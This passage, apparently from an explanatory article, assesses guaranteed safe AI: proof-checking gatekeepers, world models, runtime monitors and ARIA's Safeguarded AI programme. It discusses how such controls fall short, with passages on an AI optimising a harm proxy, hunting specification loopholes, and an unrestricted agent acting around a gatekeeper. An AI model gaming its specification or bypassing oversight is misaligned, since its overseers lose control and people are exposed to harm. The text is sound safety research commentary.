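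This meets the demand for exactness, but someone still has to show that the model leaves nothing out. Hatfield-Dodds's doubts about biology also apply to interactions between proteins. The test also covers only one kind of harm, and a DNA sequence could instead code for a toxin.

An over-approximation, like other sound abstractions, can be too broad to be useful. A critic who attended the workshop where the framework was developed called it "risible" to claim that sound models can avoid this problem in realistic settings.

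One of the framework's authors prefers an easier task for DNA. A biosafety board would approve a list of sequences, and the gatekeeper would ensure that a synthesis machine makes only those. This would need no model of biology, but the proof wouldn't cover the board's judgement.

Modelling people is harder still. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest treating human behaviour as nondeterministic, so that the proof covers everything a person might do. But someone might misuse almost any advice, so a verifier that allowed for this would reject nearly all of it. Ammann concedes that the approach is less suited to problems that depend on what individuals do, and doesn't consider it promising for chatbots.

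### Can harm be defined?

Dalrymple and colleagues describe this difficulty themselves. Proving that a chatbot never gives harmful advice would require a definition of harm, and people disagree about borderline cases. A measurable substitute may track harm well under normal conditions but fail once an AI optimises for the substitute. Planners have the same problem, because an optimal plan breaks any unwritten rule if following the rule would make the plan longer.

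Young argues in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that the limits of specifying correct behaviour are fundamental, not just practical. He shows that even simplified versions of the problem of a system checking the meaning of its own output are NP-complete, so no known method solves every case quickly. This result doesn't by itself rule out useful guarantees, because classical planning is at least as hard in the worst case and planners still solve many large tasks.

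Ammann's main reply is that designers can list the states a particular system must never enter, such as unsafe voltages in a power grid, and state its goal separately, without having to define harm in general. AI tools can look for surprising behaviour that the specification allows. Dalrymple and colleagues also exclude open-ended goals such as "produce as much as possible". An AI that can completely satisfy its specification has less reason to keep looking for loopholes.

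These replies work where people can name the dangerous states, but not for an assistant that answers any question. Ammann adds that other approaches to AI safety face the same gap between what people intend and what they specify. That is a fair reason not to reject this approach in favour of another, but it doesn't narrow the gap.

### What happens outside the model?

Dickson uses NASA's Perseverance mission to show how little a proof may cover. He writes that the lander's software was guaranteed only to run as designed. Nobody proved that the lander would land safely on Mars, or that a defective transistor wouldn't make the software fail. He also asks how anyone can know that a physical machine matches the one in the proof, with no manufacturing defects or secret backdoors.

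Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. The guarantee can also take errors in the model into account. Suppose a policy provably keeps the rules for *n* steps in the model, and the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. The policy then keeps the rules in reality with probability at least

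(1 − ε)ⁿ

If ε is one in a thousand, this is about 90 percent for 100 steps but 37 percent for 1,000. To reach 99 percent for 1,000 steps, ε would have to be about one in 100,000. A proof can't establish that ε is this low, so engineers would have to test for it. If errors are independent, they would need to observe about 300,000 steps without an error to be 95 percent confident that ε is low enough. They would also have to assume that future conditions resemble those in the test, which is the weakness of testing that the framework was meant to overcome.

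Ammann relies on runtime monitors and backup systems for the remaining risk. A monitor can test whether the model that the proof depends on still holds, so her critic from the workshop, who supports monitoring, goes too far in saying that a real guarantee would make it pointless. But, as in the data store, a monitor may miss a change or detect it too late. To answer Dickson's question about the machine, Ammann suggests cryptographic checks that link a proof to a particular system, though she acknowledges that these require hardware that nobody has tampered with.

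### Would the proofs cost too much?

Formal verification has always taken a lot of expert labour. Ammann expects AI to change this, and notes that success rates on miniF2F, a set of formal mathematics problems, rose from 26 to 63 percent in a year. Dalrymple and colleagues add that much of this work needs to be done only once, because developers can use the same world model and specification to check many AI systems.

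Dickson had already accepted that AI would help with proofs, but he objected that the hardest work comes earlier, in modelling and specification. If that work needs a superintelligent AI, the help will come too late to make such an AI safe.

Developments since then support both sides. Language models now write proofs for whole planning domains, which makes the effort of proving look like a much less serious problem. But their translations of informal instructions still contain errors that no validator can catch. Ammann's programme thesis *Safeguarded AI* (2026) says that as verification scales up, the need for trust becomes concentrated in the specifications and assumptions, and it calls for new tools to help people audit them. This is close to Dickson's point. The tools are still a research goal.

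### Would a less constrained competitor win?

An AI that acts only when it has a proof may be slower and less useful than one that acts freely. Hatfield-Dodds likes the idea of using AI to write verified software, but calls it "uncompetitive" as a replacement for generally capable AI. The author who proposed the list of DNA sequences disagrees, arguing that an AI that accepts only formal problems and returns solutions with proofs could solve any problem people want solved. Another reader asked what fraction of economically valuable work could be specified that precisely, and Ammann's published response gives no estimate.

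In narrow domains the disadvantage may be small or absent. Soteria's agents completed more airline and retail tasks within the rules than unprotected agents did. But a company that wants an AI to run a research department can buy only an unverified one.

The proposed solution is coordination. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that nuclear treaties have depended on each side being able to verify the other's actions. AI developers and governments could use proofs in the same way, since each can check a proof without trusting the others. Proofs would make an agreement easier to enforce, but they don't give anyone a reason to sign it. The clearest evidence on this point comes from a British programme that set out to build support for gatekeepers.

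### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government research funder, gave Safeguarded AI a budget of £59 million. Dalrymple directed the programme at first. Ammann later succeeded him, so her replies to critics come from someone with a large stake in the idea. The original thesis of 2024 aimed to show that frontier AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind gatekeepers. Much of the plan has since changed:

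| Original plan | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Build languages for world models and specifications, and tools to check certificates | Continues with a wider scope |
| Give £18 million to one organisation to develop AI that uses the tools | Cancelled, with the money moved to the tools |
| Fund applications in physical systems such as energy networks | First projects run to completion, but ARIA cancelled the second phase and moved to cybersecurity |
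| Build international agreement on gatekeepers | No longer a main aim |

In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that AI had improved faster than he expected, and that many of the abilities the £18 million was meant to develop now seemed likely to appear without it. Other changes are less favourable to the original idea. According to Ammann's thesis, timely international consensus on gatekeepers has become "less likely". A gatekeeper also can't restrain an AI that people can use without one, and according to ARIA's programme page, *Safeguarded AI*, rapid progress has falsified the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available.

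By June 2026, ARIA listed 22 theory projects that together are meant to precisely define the new modelling languages. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) reported that nine teams in the applications part would work on quantitative guarantees. One of these teams, working on medicine supply chains, has interviewed more than 80 people in the industry and built a library of mathematical models.

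ARIA is now spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects, whose goals range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. It is also inviting more teams to build security software with machine-checked proofs in eight-week cycles, while a separate team attacks the results. The funding is £2.5 million to £3.5 million per team, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's notice of the call.

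ARIA's programme pages describe no test of a complete gatekeeper and give no figures for how well the new tools perform, though individual teams may have published results separately. The programme runs until the end of 2027, so it may still produce a convincing demonstration, but most likely of secure software rather than a gatekeeper for general-purpose AI.

### Guarantees for bounded tasks

The evidence for planning with guarantees is strong for tasks with a clear model and a short list of rules. Planners with machine-checked proofs already exist, and so do verified programs that solve every task in a domain. Ammann's thesis cites HACMS, a programme of the American defence research agency DARPA that used verified components such as seL4, a small operating system core. These components withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, including a crewed helicopter.

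These results show that a proof can matter outside the computer. They were possible because the designers chose components small enough to verify, and because the proofs covered particular properties of the software, not the safety of every flight. One defender of guaranteed safe AI argues more generally, in a comment under Dickson's essay, that nobody has to verify arbitrary software if engineers design their systems to be verifiable.

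### Guarantees for one institution or infrastructure

An AI that manages a power grid, a supply chain or a hospital's schedule is a much harder case, and the evidence is only partial. Ammann considers such systems a good fit where the science is well understood and small disturbances don't grow unpredictably. She cites the use of related methods in aviation and railways.

The mathematics for continuous systems is also improving. To prove that a controller brings a grid back to its normal state x*, engineers can look for a Lyapunov function V, which acts as a measure of distance from that state:

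V(x*) = 0, and V(x) > 0 in every other state

V(x′) < V(x) whenever the system moves from a state x ≠ x* to x′

Under suitable technical conditions, the system must then settle at x*. One neural network can control the grid while another learns V, and the checker only has to confirm that V has these properties. This is the same division of labour as with a planner's certificates. The method is still at the research stage, and ARIA cancelled the second phase of applications that could have tested such guarantees in physical infrastructure.

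Ammann argues that many narrow applications could together cover a large part of the economy. But proving each application safe separately doesn't automatically prove that they are safe together. Suppose data has been moved, but nobody has verified the new copy. One agent may delete the old copy only while a verified backup exists, and another may delete the backup only while the old copy exists. Each agent is safe if nothing else changes. But if both check at the same time and then delete, only the unverified copy remains. Engineers would have to verify the two agents together or prove that neither breaks the other's assumptions. An institution also includes people, who are the hardest part to model.

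### Guarantees for an unrestricted agent

No experiment or proof supports a comparable guarantee for an AI that can pursue any task, talk to anyone and act through any channel. Ammann doesn't claim one, and presents guaranteed safe AI as a way to contain systems within a certain range of ability. She excludes systems that can discover and exploit new physical principles by computation alone. Such a system could act in ways that no existing world model describes.

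Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, argue mathematically against the strongest version of the claim. They define a safe system as one that never makes a false claim, trust as the assumption that the system is safe, and general intelligence as always matching or exceeding human ability. They prove these three properties are incompatible. The definitions are very strict, since a system fails the last one if a person can solve a single problem that it can't. The result therefore leaves room for a safe system that outperforms people at almost everything.

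The more serious, practical obstacle is that a gatekeeper protects people only if everything the AI does has to pass through it, and an unrestricted agent can by definition act in other ways. Supporters reply that a powerful AI will find any weakness that nobody has proved absent, so a complex system without a proof is probably unsafe. If they are right, that is a strong reason to keep such an agent restricted, but it doesn't provide a way to prove that an unrestricted one is safe.
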